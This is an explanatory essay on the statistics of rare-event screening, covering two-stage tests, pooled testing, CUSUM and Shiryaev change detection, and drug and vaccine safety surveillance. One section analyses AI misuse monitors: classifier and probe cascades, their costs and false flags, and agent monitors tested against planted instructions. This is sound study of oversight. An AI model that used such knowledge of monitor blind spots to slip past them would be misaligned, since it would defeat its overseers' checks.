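With the bell-curve scores, a cut-off of 330 captures about a third of positives and produces about 3,000 false flags in 10 million cases instead of 117,000. An operator has to find this cut-off by trial and error, because raising it lowers the capture probability and so makes each miss more costly.

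The argument fails if the test misses every case from the same source for the same reason. For example, a test may miss an unusual strain of a virus every time, and then there is no next capture. The argument also doesn't apply where a single case can be catastrophic. If the source is growing, the average number of further cases before the next capture is the same, but they arrive faster, so more of them occur while officials prepare a response.

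### Adding a second test

A second, more accurate test can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the first test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second has the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the two tests err independently, the 10 million cases divide as follows.

| | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
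| Flagged by the first test | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Flagged by both tests | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The likelihood ratios of the two positive results multiply to give 90 × 900 = 81,000, which raises the prior odds of about 1 in 100,000 to 0.81.

The screen costs *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub> per case, where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the prices of the two tests and *e*, the escalation rate, is about 1%. If the first test costs one cent and the second a dollar, the total is about $200,000. Running the second test on every case would cost $10 million and find 90 positives instead of 81, but with 10,000 false flags instead of 100.

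Without a second test, the operator can either act on all 100,000 flags or ignore them all. The table compares the cheaper of these two policies with the two-stage screen and gives the highest price per case at which the second test is worthwhile.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Best policy without a second test | Highest price worth paying, as a share of a false flag's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ignore all flags | 8% |
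| 1,000 | Ignore all flags | 81% |
| 10,000 | Act on all flags | 10% |
| 20,000 | Act on all flags | None |

The second test is most valuable when the first result leaves the decision nearly balanced, which in this example happens when a miss is about as bad as 1,100 false flags. If a miss is much less serious than that, few flags are worth pursuing. If it is much more serious, the nine positives that the second test wrongly clears outweigh the false flags it removes, so the operator should lower the second test's cut-off or do without the test.

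A second test cannot recover a positive that the first one missed. Even a perfect second test would find only 90 of the 100 positives here, so the first test needs a low cut-off. The cost-based rule also leads to a low cut-off, because a false flag from the first test costs only one second test. If a second test costs a tenth as much as acting on a false flag, the cut-off for the first test falls from about 10 to about 1.

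HIV screening data show why a higher first cut-off can be tempting. *Sample‐to‐cutoff ratios using Architect HIV Ag/Ab Combo* covers 84,675 cases, 84 of which were positive. At a cut-off of 1.00, the first test flagged 192 cases, 108 of them wrongly. A second kind of test, the Western blot, was used to check positive results. Raising the first cut-off to 9.64 would have reduced the false flags to seven and still caught all 84 positives.

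But the higher cut-off would have saved only 101 follow-up tests. It lost none of the 84 positives, but by the rule of three the true loss could still be as high as about 3.5%, or three in 84. If a missed infection costs more than about 34 follow-up tests, we can't conclude from these results that the higher cut-off is cheaper. The researchers also calculated the best cut-off from the same cases on which they reported its accuracy, which tends to make it look more accurate than it will be on new cases.

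A second limit is that tests often err on the same cases. Suppose 1% of the negatives that the first test flags have a harmless feature that always triggers the second test. The two-stage screen would then produce about 1,100 false flags instead of 100, and the predictive value would fall from 45% to 7%. The operator should therefore measure the second test's false-positive rate on escalated cases, not on ordinary ones. Overlapping misses are less harmful, because if the second test misses only positives that the first already missed, the screen finds 90 positives instead of 81.

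### Two-stage screens in AI traffic

Developers of AI models use two-stage screens to look for misuse in very large numbers of conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of such a screen, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier read every exchange and escalated about 10% to a larger one that cost about three times as much to run. By the formula above, this version costs 1/3 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total, so halving the escalation rate would have cut the total by only about 12%.

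A first stage that needs less compute saved far more. The later version uses a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the AI model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Compute use should therefore fall from 43% to about 5.5% of the larger classifier's, an eightfold reduction, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a 40-fold reduction compared with their original single classifier, but a factor of about three came from using a newer, more efficient model at the second stage.

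In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the later version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published system of this kind. The version with two classifiers and no probe had flagged slightly fewer, 0.036%. At a rate of 0.05%, 10 million queries would still produce 5,000 flags. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those flags, or 2%, could be correct.

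Averaging the probe's score with the second classifier's also improved accuracy. The probe's scores correlated less with that classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, probably because the probe uses different information. The researchers measured this on attempted misuse, so it is better evidence about misses than about false flags.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with a language model by setting two cut-offs. The system passes queries that score below the lower cut-off, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones between them to the language model. This saves the money that a screen requiring two flags would spend on confirming clear cases.

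The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The paper gives the share of queries sent to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. It reports that a combination could beat the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

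Kramár and colleagues set the probe's cut-off by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary queries ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed. This is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 10, so at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, one missed attack would count as much as 10,000 false flags, as in the first example. They had started with a ratio of 50, but the system missed too many attacks. For their chosen type of probe, lowering the ratio to 10 raised the false-positive rate on ordinary short queries from 0.2% to 0.7% and cut the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9%.

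Their results also show that both stages can wrongly flag the same kinds of query. The second stage, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged about 0.3% of ordinary short queries but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The probe flagged such questions about ten times as often as ordinary queries, so they are likely to make up a large share of what it escalates. An estimate of the second stage's false flags based on ordinary queries would therefore be far too low.

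Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that limit, a monitor that judged the agent's actions using the whole conversation as context detected 94% of cases where the user had a harmful goal, and nearly all cases where an outsider had planted harmful instructions.

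Some monitors could not meet even this generous limit. One gave its highest score to so many harmless transcripts that no cut-off brought its false-positive rate below 63% in the tests with planted instructions. On most of the underlying models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent refused a harmful request at the first sign of harm. These are false positives if the aim is to stop harmful actions, though a developer looking for malicious users might want to see them.

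A limit of 10% is 200 times the flag rate in Anthropic's trial and would mean a million false flags in 10 million conversations. The results therefore show how well such monitors could work as a first stage, but not how many harmful cases they would find if every flag blocked a user or required human review.

A monitor's cost also depends on how much it reads. If it rereads the entire conversation at every new message, the total text it reads grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 70 messages of equal length, it reads about 35 times as much as a monitor that reads each message once.

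### Testing samples in pools

A laboratory can also save tests by mixing samples. In the scheme that Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943, the laboratory combines *k* samples and tests the mixture once. If the result is negative, it clears all *k* people. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each of them separately. The average number of tests per person is

1/*k* + 1 − (1 − π)<sup>*k*</sup> ≈ 1/*k* + *k*π

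The first term is each person's share of the pooled test, and the second is the chance of needing an individual test. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at *k* = 1/√π, which gives about 2√π tests per person.

| Base rate | Best pool size (approximate) | Tests per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.001% | 316 | 0.006 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, pooling saves about 94% of tests, even without a cheaper first test. Above a base rate of about 31%, it never saves any, because too many pools are positive.

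These pool sizes assume that the test can detect one positive sample among *k*, but mixing dilutes that sample *k*-fold. PCR, the standard laboratory test for a virus, roughly doubles the genetic material in each cycle, so a pool of 32 needs about five more cycles to reach the same signal. If the positive sample was already close to the limit of detection, the pool may test negative. The individual tests can't catch that missed case, because only samples from positive pools are retested.

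This is one reason to use smaller pools than the formula suggests. Covid-19 testing programmes mostly mixed 4 to 20 samples per pool, though some laboratories in Israel used up to 64. At a base rate of 0.1%, pools of ten require 0.11 tests per person, which is 75% more than the optimum but still 89% fewer than testing everyone individually.

The formula also assumes that positives are spread evenly among the pools. If four infected members of a family are in the same pool of 32, the laboratory runs 32 individual tests. If it shuffles the samples and the four end up in different pools, it runs 128. Putting people who are likely to infect each other in the same pool therefore saves tests.

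However, clustering makes the workload unpredictable. A laboratory that receives 10,000 samples a day and tests them in pools of 32 needs about 630 tests at a base rate of 0.1%. If an outbreak raises the base rate to 10%, 97% of the pools will be positive and the laboratory will need almost 10,000 tests. Pooling then saves almost nothing, and nearly everyone has to wait for a second round of testing during the outbreak that the programme was meant to catch. The laboratory can avoid this by switching to smaller pools or individual tests as soon as the share of positive pools starts to rise.

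If the aim is only to learn whether positive cases exist, individual tests are unnecessary until a pool tests positive. A wastewater sample works like a very large pool, covering a whole town with one test. But it is also extremely dilute, which is why wastewater monitoring performed poorly in the Wuhan simulation.

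## When do accumulating counts justify an alarm?

When some positives are normal, as with the leaking bottles, the operator must judge from the running count whether the rate has risen. Suppose a manufacturer normally receives one report of a certain fault every two months, and a new supplier's part raises the rate to two a month. The manufacturer wants to notice the rise quickly but will accept only one false alarm per 100 months on average. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*.

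The simplest method is the *Shewhart chart*, which raises an alarm when a single month's count reaches a fixed limit. If reports arrive independently, a limit of three would cause a false alarm about once in 70 months at the old rate, which is too often. A limit of four would cause one only about once in 571 months, so the limit has to be four. But at the new rate, only one month in seven has four or more reports, so the average delay is seven months. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that the chart is the best method for catching a change at the moment it occurs. Its average delay is longer than that of other methods because it uses only the current month's count. For example, three reports in each of two successive months are strong evidence of a rise, but they don't trigger an alarm.

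### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from successive months. It gives each month a score, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of that month's count, here comparing the new rate with the old one. For independent reports, a month with *x* reports scores

score = *x* × ln(λ<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>0</sub>) − (λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>)

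where λ<sub>0</sub> is the old monthly rate and λ<sub>1</sub> the new one. With rates of 0.5 and 2, this is 1.386*x* − 1.5. A month without reports scores −1.50, one report scores −0.11, two score +1.27 and three score +2.66.

The operator adds each month's score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Without the reset, ten quiet years would leave a large negative total that new evidence would have to offset before it could trigger an alarm. Because of the reset, the total measures the evidence for a change that began at whichever past date best fits the data.

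Each score is 1.386 times the count, minus 1.08, so staff could use a simplified version by hand. Each month they would add the number of reports to a running total and subtract one, never letting the total go below zero, and raise an alarm when it reaches three. The table shows both versions over nine months, with the rate rising at the start of month 6.

| Month | Reports | Score | CUSUM total | Simplified total |
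|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.27 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | +2.66 | 2.66 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.11 | 2.55 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | +1.27 | 3.82 | 3 (alarm) |
| 9 | 2 | +1.27 | 5.09 (alarm) | |

The CUSUM threshold here is ln(100), or 4.61. Setting the threshold to the logarithm of the required false-alarm interval guarantees an interval at least that long. The guarantee is cautious, since an alarm at four in the simplified version, which corresponds closely to a threshold of 4.61, has a false-alarm interval of about 630 months. Its average delay is 4.5 months, compared with seven months for the Shewhart chart, which has a similar false-alarm interval. An alarm at three has an interval of 174 months and a delay of 3.5 months, which meets the manufacturer's requirement. With an alarm at two, the interval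 would be only 46 months.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a noisy signal whose average rises by a tenth of its standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the rise 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have shortened the delay but caused a false alarm almost 400 observations before the change.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all procedures with the same false-alarm interval, provided that observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known. The worst case is a change that begins when the total is at zero, so that no earlier random rise gives the procedure a head start. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe how this criterion can be interpreted as a contest with an adversary who watches the data and starts the change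 at the most inconvenient moment. This assumption is pessimistic for a fault such as a worn seal, though reasonable for sabotage.

### Shiryaev's procedure

An operator who knows roughly how often changes occur can use that knowledge. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev assumed that the change has the same small chance, ρ, of happening in each period, and his procedure tracks the probability *P* that it has already happened. Each month the operator updates *P* in two steps:

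1. Add the chance that the change has just happened, which raises *P* to *P* + (1 − *P*)ρ.
2. Convert the result to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio of the month's count, and convert back to a probability.

The operator raises an alarm when *P* reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 20%. This probability is a useful measure here because a change always comes eventually in the model.

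For the counts in the table and a ρ of 1%, *P* is 1.3% after month 5, 25% after month 6, 24% after month 7, 54% after month 8, and 81% after month 9. Quiet months lower *P* without an explicit reset, but it never stays at zero because the first step raises it again each month.

Shiryaev's procedure has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm, if the operator has the right rates and the right ρ. The choice between it and CUSUM therefore depends mainly on whether anyone has a credible estimate of ρ, and CUSUM is easier to defend for a fault that has never occurred before.

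### How long does detection take?

Before the change, the average monthly score in the example is 0.5 × 1.386 − 1.5, or −0.81, so the CUSUM total tends to fall back to zero. Afterwards the average is 2 × 1.386 − 1.5, or +1.27, and the total climbs at that rate. This second average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, *D*, of the new distribution from the old one. It measures how much evidence one observation provides, on average, that the change has happened. The time to reach the threshold is therefore about

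delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / *D*

In the example this is 4.61/1.27, or 3.6 months. The formula is a *first-order law*, meaning that its percentage error shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer. In that limit no procedure can do better. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, extending that interval from 100 months to 10,000 only doubles the delay. Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. If a measurement follows a bell curve and its average shifts by δ standard deviations, *D* is δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long.

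For Shiryaev's procedure, the delay is about ln(1/α)/(*D* + |ln(1 − ρ)|), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The term |ln(1 − ρ)| reflects what the operator learns from the passage of time alone. With a ρ of 1% it is 0.01, which adds little to a *D* of 1.27.

### What does it cost to read only some of the reports?

Suppose the manufacturer can investigate only a random 10% of reports. It then observes rates of 0.05 and 0.2 a month, and *D* falls to a tenth of its value. By the first-order law, the delay rises from 3.6 months to 36. Investigating a random share *p* of reports therefore multiplies the delay by 1/*p*, whereas for an event that grows exponentially it adds only log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) doubling times.

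The difference arises because a step change produces evidence at a constant rate, so a 10% sample takes ten times as many months to accumulate the same amount. If cases keep doubling, the number of sampled reports doubles too, and after 3.3 doublings the 10% sample contains as many reports a month as the full stream did at the start.

The added delay can be even shorter if the growing event is hidden in a large, steady background. While the extra cases are few compared with the background, the evidence per month is proportional to the square of their number, so it quadruples each time they double. Reading only 10% of reports then delays detection by about 1.7 doubling times.

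### How far can the law be trusted at low counts?

The first-order law gives a delay of 3.6 months, close to the simplified rule's 3.5 months, but the agreement is partly luck. The law takes the logarithm of a time, so its answer depends on the unit. In weeks, the same false-alarm interval is 435 and *D* is 0.29, which gives a delay of 4.8 months. Using days instead gives 6.3 months. The choice of unit becomes unimportant only when the false-alarm interval is enormously long.

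The 36-month estimate for the 10% sample is far too pessimistic. The manufacturer could raise an alarm whenever two sampled reports arrive less than 5.75 months apart. At the old rate, sampled reports arrive every 20 months on average, and this rule gives one false alarm per 100 months. At the new rate, the rule takes 12.3 months on average to raise an alarm, even with no recent report to start from.

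The sampled stream detects a change much sooner than the law predicts because a limit of one false alarm every 100 months is easier for it to meet. The full stream contains about 50 background reports in that time, but the sample contains only five, so the operator can act on much less evidence. A stream thinned to 10% behaves exactly like the full stream slowed down tenfold, so its delay is ten times as long only if the false-alarm interval is also ten times as long. For a fixed interval, thinning to a fraction *p* multiplies the delay by at most 1/*p*, and the factor approaches 1/*p* as the interval grows.

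The law can also underestimate the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's procedure for a bell curve whose average shifts by one standard deviation, with a ρ of 1%. When the probability of a false alarm was 12%, detection took 6.9 observations on average, compared with 4.1 under the first-order formula. When the probability was about 6 in a million, detection took 27.6 observations on average, compared with 23.7 under the formula. A more refined formula in the same work overestimated the delay by 49% in the first case and 9% in the second. An operator with few reports or a short false-alarm interval should therefore simulate the chosen rule rather than rely on either formula.

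### Observing less while nothing is happening

Random thinning is wasteful because it keeps skipping observations after suspicious results, when further observations are most valuable. Under *observation control*, the operator instead samples sparsely while the evidence for a change is weak and takes every observation once the evidence strengthens.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* adds a second, lower threshold to Shiryaev's procedure, producing *DE-Shiryaev* (DE for "data-efficient"). While *P* is below the lower threshold, the operator skips observations and applies only the first updating step, which raises *P* slowly. Once *P* reaches the lower threshold, the operator observes again. With further evidence, *P* either reaches the alarm threshold or falls back below the lower one, which starts another pause.

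With a ρ of 1% and a lower threshold of 20%, the operator skips the first 23 observations. If later evidence reduces *P* to 10%, the next pause lasts 12. The stronger the evidence that nothing has changed, the longer the pause. In most practical cases the operator can set the upper threshold from the permitted probability of a false alarm and the lower one from the observation budget, without adjusting them together. Two thresholds were not always optimal in the study, but the exceptions occurred when a change was very likely in each period, for instance with a ρ of 70%, which has little relevance to rare events.

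The *DE-CuSum* procedure applies the same idea when ρ is unknown. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* describes how it works:

1. While the total is zero or higher, take every observation and add its score, as in CUSUM.
2. If the total falls below zero, leave it there instead of resetting it, and stop observing.
3. For each skipped observation, add a fixed amount μ. When the total gets back to zero, start observing again.
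4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds the upper threshold.

The length of a pause is the shortfall divided by μ, rounded up, so a smaller μ means fewer observations. Before the change, the share of observations taken is roughly μ/(μ + *D*<sub>0</sub>), where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the average amount by which the total falls per observation at the old rate. In the fault-report example *D*<sub>0</sub> is 0.81, so staff would set μ to 0.81 to read about half the months. After a month without reports, which takes the total from zero to −1.5, they would skip two months.

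### How much does observation control save?

Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm probabilities, DE-Shiryaev used less than half as many observations before the change as the full procedure, with a delay within 10% of the full procedure's. The original study reports a possible saving of up to 70%. In simulations of DE-CuSum with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, taking half the observations lengthened the delay only a little, and taking a quarter lengthened it by about six observations.

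In the same tests, both procedures clearly outperformed skipping observations by coin toss. Under the first-order law, observing a random half of the time doubles the delay because it halves the evidence per period. Observation control adds a roughly constant delay, because the main risk is that the change begins during a pause. Once the pause ends, the evidence soon keeps the total above zero, and the procedure takes nearly every observation. With a shift of 0.75 standard deviations and a false-alarm interval of 1,000 observations, the law gives a delay of about 25 observations for CUSUM and 49 with coin tosses. The advantage of observation control over coin tosses grows with the required false-alarm interval.

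DE-CuSum also produces fewer false alarms than CUSUM at the same threshold, because it takes fewer observations. If it takes a quarter as many, its false alarms are about four times as far apart, so the operator can lower the threshold to reduce the delay somewhat.

The main danger is a very long pause. A single extreme observation can push the total far below zero, and a change that starts immediately afterwards goes unnoticed until the pause ends. With bell-curve data the pause can be arbitrarily long, so the worst-case delay is infinite unless the operator caps the pause. Counts of reports have a natural cap, because no month can score lower than one without reports, but the resulting pause may still be too long. To read only 10% of months, the manufacturer would need a μ of 0.09, and after one month without reports it would skip the next 17. Observation control is therefore best suited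 to streams with many observations within the delay that the operator can tolerate, such as readings from a battery-powered sensor.

The theory also assumes that a skipped observation is lost. Written reports usually remain on file, so when the total starts to rise, staff can go back and read the ones they skipped. This should make a pause less harmful, though it doesn't help if nobody reads any reports for 17 months.

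### When the size of the rise is unknown

Both CUSUM and Shiryaev's procedure require a value for the new rate in advance. If the manufacturer prepares for two reports a month and the rate rises only to one, the simplified rule adds one a month on average and subtracts one a month. The total then reaches three only by chance, after about 15 months on average instead of 3.5. A larger rise than expected does not delay the alarm, which comes after about a month and a half if the rate rises to four.

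One solution, the *generalised likelihood ratio* method, is to try every combination of new rate and start date each month and use the one that fits the data best. Another is to average the evidence over a range of possible rates. As false alarms become very rare, both methods match the first-order delay of a procedure designed for the true new rate. But the operator usually can't compute either from a single running total, and has to keep past observations and repeat the calculation as new ones arrive. Using only a recent window of data reduces the work.

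A *robust* procedure is simpler. The operator chooses the smallest rise that matters and runs CUSUM as if that were the true rise. For counts of independent reports, CUSUM then detects any larger rise at least as quickly as the smallest one, but more slowly than if it had been designed for the larger rise. If the manufacturer prepares for a rate of one and the true rate is two, the first-order law gives a delay of 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that a robust procedure can still beat the generalised likelihood ratio method when the permitted false-alarm rate is moderate.

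*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) combines the robust approach with DE-CuSum. In simulations with normally distributed data, the procedure used half of the observations before the change and detected the change almost as fast as robust CUSUM, which used every observation.

They also applied it to daily COVID-19 cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and St. Louis County, Missouri, for the 200 days from 22 January 2020. To imitate a background of other infections, they added random counts averaging one a day and set the procedure to detect a rise to two or more. With a threshold of ln(1,000), both this procedure and the version that used every day's count raised an alarm within a week of the start of a substantial rise in each county.

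This is weak evidence that observation control helps, because skipping days by coin toss also detected both outbreaks and was notably quick in St. Louis. The test was easy because the background was about one case a day and the epidemic soon produced far more. Cases were also growing rather than jumping to a new constant rate, and when cases are growing, discarding half the data at random should delay detection by no more than about one doubling time. A small, lasting rise in a noisy count would be a better test.

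### When the baseline is wrong

The old rate is usually easier to estimate than the new one because changes are rare, which leaves plenty of time to measure the old rate. But when reports are few, measuring it still takes years. A year at 0.5 reports a month produces six reports on average, so chance alone makes the estimated rate uncertain by about 0.2 reports a month in either direction. If the true rate is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the simplified rule's false-alarm interval is 47 months instead of 174.

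The baseline can also drift. If sales grow by 40% and the fault rate per product stays the same, the rate of reports rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and false alarms become almost four times as frequent. The manufacturer can correct for this by making the expected number of reports proportional to the number of products in use. A change in people's willingness to report is harder to correct for because it doesn't show up in sales figures. Continually re-estimating the baseline from recent data avoids some of these false alarms, but it may also hide a slow, real rise by absorbing it into the baseline.

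Basic CUSUM also assumes that reports are independent. Suppose every faulty product leads to two reports in the same month, one from the customer and one from the shop. If the average stays at 0.5 reports a month, the false-alarm interval of the simplified rule falls from 174 months to 30. Merging reports of the same incident before counting them solves this problem. For more complicated dependence, Xie and colleagues describe a general version of CUSUM that scores each observation by its probability given all the earlier ones. It has a similar first-order law, but it requires a model of how the observations depend on each other.

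### Watching many streams at once

A manufacturer with 1,000 products could run CUSUM on each. If each had a false-alarm interval of 100 months, the company would get ten false alarms a month. To get only one per 100 months overall, it would need an interval of about 100,000 months for each product. By the first-order law, this raises the detection delay from 3.6 months to 9.0. The increase is moderate for a thousandfold longer interval because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval.

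Adding all the reports together would avoid multiplying false alarms, but it would hide a problem with one product. The company receives 500 reports a month in total, with a normal variation of about 22. If a faulty part adds 1.5 reports a month, the first-order law gives a detection delay of about 2,000 months. Combining the reports works better if a shared component raises the rate of every product by 10%. The total then rises from 500 to 550, which takes about two months to detect, while separate monitoring would take centuries.

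An operator who doesn't know how widely a problem will spread can monitor both the total and the individual products, and divide the permitted false alarms between them. If each is allowed one false alarm per 200 months, the predicted delay in detecting a problem with a single product increases by only about half a month. Some problems affect a small group of products, which falls between the single-product and widespread cases. Xie and colleagues note that changes in large sensor networks often have this structure, which specialised methods can use to detect weak signals sooner.

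A single disturbance can also raise the totals in many streams at once. For example, a news story about one product can prompt customers to report faults in the others too. The average number of false alarms over several years may look acceptable, but they arrive in the same week, when staff have time to investigate only a few.

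## How do drug and vaccine safety systems find rare harms in voluntary reports?

The manufacturer in the last section knew roughly how many fault reports to expect, but drug regulators often don't. Trials before approval usually include too few people to reveal a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so once a product is on sale, regulators also rely on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected harms. In the United States, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run jointly. *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* explains that anyone can submit a report, however implausible the link to the vaccine.

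### A capture probability that nobody chose

Most cases never reach the regulator, because someone first has to notice the harm, suspect the product and file a report.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with the reactions found by intensive monitoring. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. The share reported therefore varied at least ninefold between studies, from 2% to 18%. Under-reporting was somewhat lower in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, but the median was still 85%.

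*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives reporting rates for individual reactions. Over six years, the Canadian reporting programme received reports of 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. In Australia, one hospital centre reported 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, and doctors reported 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis. An analyst therefore can't assume that the capture probability for one harm applies to another.

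Reminding doctors to file reports can help only if they recognise adverse reactions in the first place. In a survey reported in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 38% of health professionals said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. But of the 55 who had never reported any, 78% said they would have done so if they had recognised one.

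### Comparing reports with other reports

*Disproportionality analysis* checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than for others, so it does not require a capture probability. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about a new drug.

| | Liver failure | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |

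Liver failure accounts for 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the other reports, so the *proportional reporting ratio* is 4. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) defines a signal as a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The drug in the table meets all three conditions.

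The method needs only the reports. If doctors report every harm from a new drug five times as readily as harms from old ones, the counts of 20 and 980 both grow fivefold and the ratio stays at 4.

The method can't give a rate because the table contains neither the number of users nor the share of cases that doctors reported. Twenty reports could be every case among 10,000 users, a risk of one in 500, or 6% of the cases among ten million users, a risk of one in 30,000.

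The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to the harm. If patients send in another 1,000 reports of headaches after taking the drug, the share of liver failure falls to 1% and the ratio to 2, although the drug is no less dangerous to the liver. The ratio also depends on who uses the product. A vaccine given mainly to older adults will attract more reports of any disease of old age than one given to infants.

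*Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied four such measures to 9.8 million VAERS reports covering vaccinations from 2004 to 2024. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness, 26 vaccines exceeded the threshold on all four. Agreement among the measures is weaker confirmation than it seems because all four use the same two-by-two table and share its biases.

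### Testing the same data every week

The second tool needs a denominator. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, in 2011 for data such as health insurers' records, which show who received a vaccine as well as who fell ill. It compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number expected without any added risk, μ. If *c* is larger than μ, the test statistic is

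log likelihood ratio = μ − *c* + *c* × ln(*c*/μ)

Otherwise it is zero. This is the generalised likelihood ratio method, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the risk. The start date is known, because any added risk begins with the first dose.

Monitoring also has a planned end, usually when the expected number of cases reaches a set maximum. The designer can therefore limit the overall probability of a false alarm, typically to 5%, instead of setting a false-alarm interval as for CUSUM. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds, such as 3.47 if monitoring ends at ten expected cases. The table applies this threshold to a hypothetical vaccine for which one case per 100,000 doses would occur by chance.

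| Doses so far | Expected cases | Observed cases | Log likelihood ratio | Chance of at least this many at a single look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.30 | 8% |
| 150,000 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.42 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 2.0 | 6 | 2.59 | 1.7% |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 8 | 3.81 (signal) | 0.4% |

An ordinary test at the 5% level would have produced a signal at 200,000 doses. But repeating that test every week would raise the probability of a false alarm well above 5%, so MaxSPRT requires stronger evidence before it signals.

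The number of cases needed depends on the number expected. If monitoring ends at 20 expected cases, the threshold is 3.63, and solving the formula for μ gives these limits.

| Observed cases | Signal if the expected number is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 4.3 |

Kulldorff and Silva advise against letting one or two cases trigger a signal. Waiting for more cases can make detection faster on average, because ruling out very early false alarms allows a lower threshold later. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring at least six cases raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 94.8% and shortens the average time to a signal from 6.96 expected cases to 6.57.

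The test depends heavily on μ. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that pools health plans' records, tried sequential testing on older vaccines with known risks. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that a whooping-cough vaccine known to cause seizures appeared safer than its replacement. The comparison was misleading because recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, probably due to better data collection. As *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, the method also assumes that data from earlier looks stay the same, but health records may be revised.

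The time a harm takes to appear also delays detection. If a harm can appear up to 30 days after a dose, the count of harms from this week's doses is incomplete for another 30 days.

For voluntary reports, μ would have to be the expected number of reports, which is the background number of cases multiplied by the capture probability. Nobody knows the capture probability, so the test can't give a firm result.

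### RotaShield, 1998–1999

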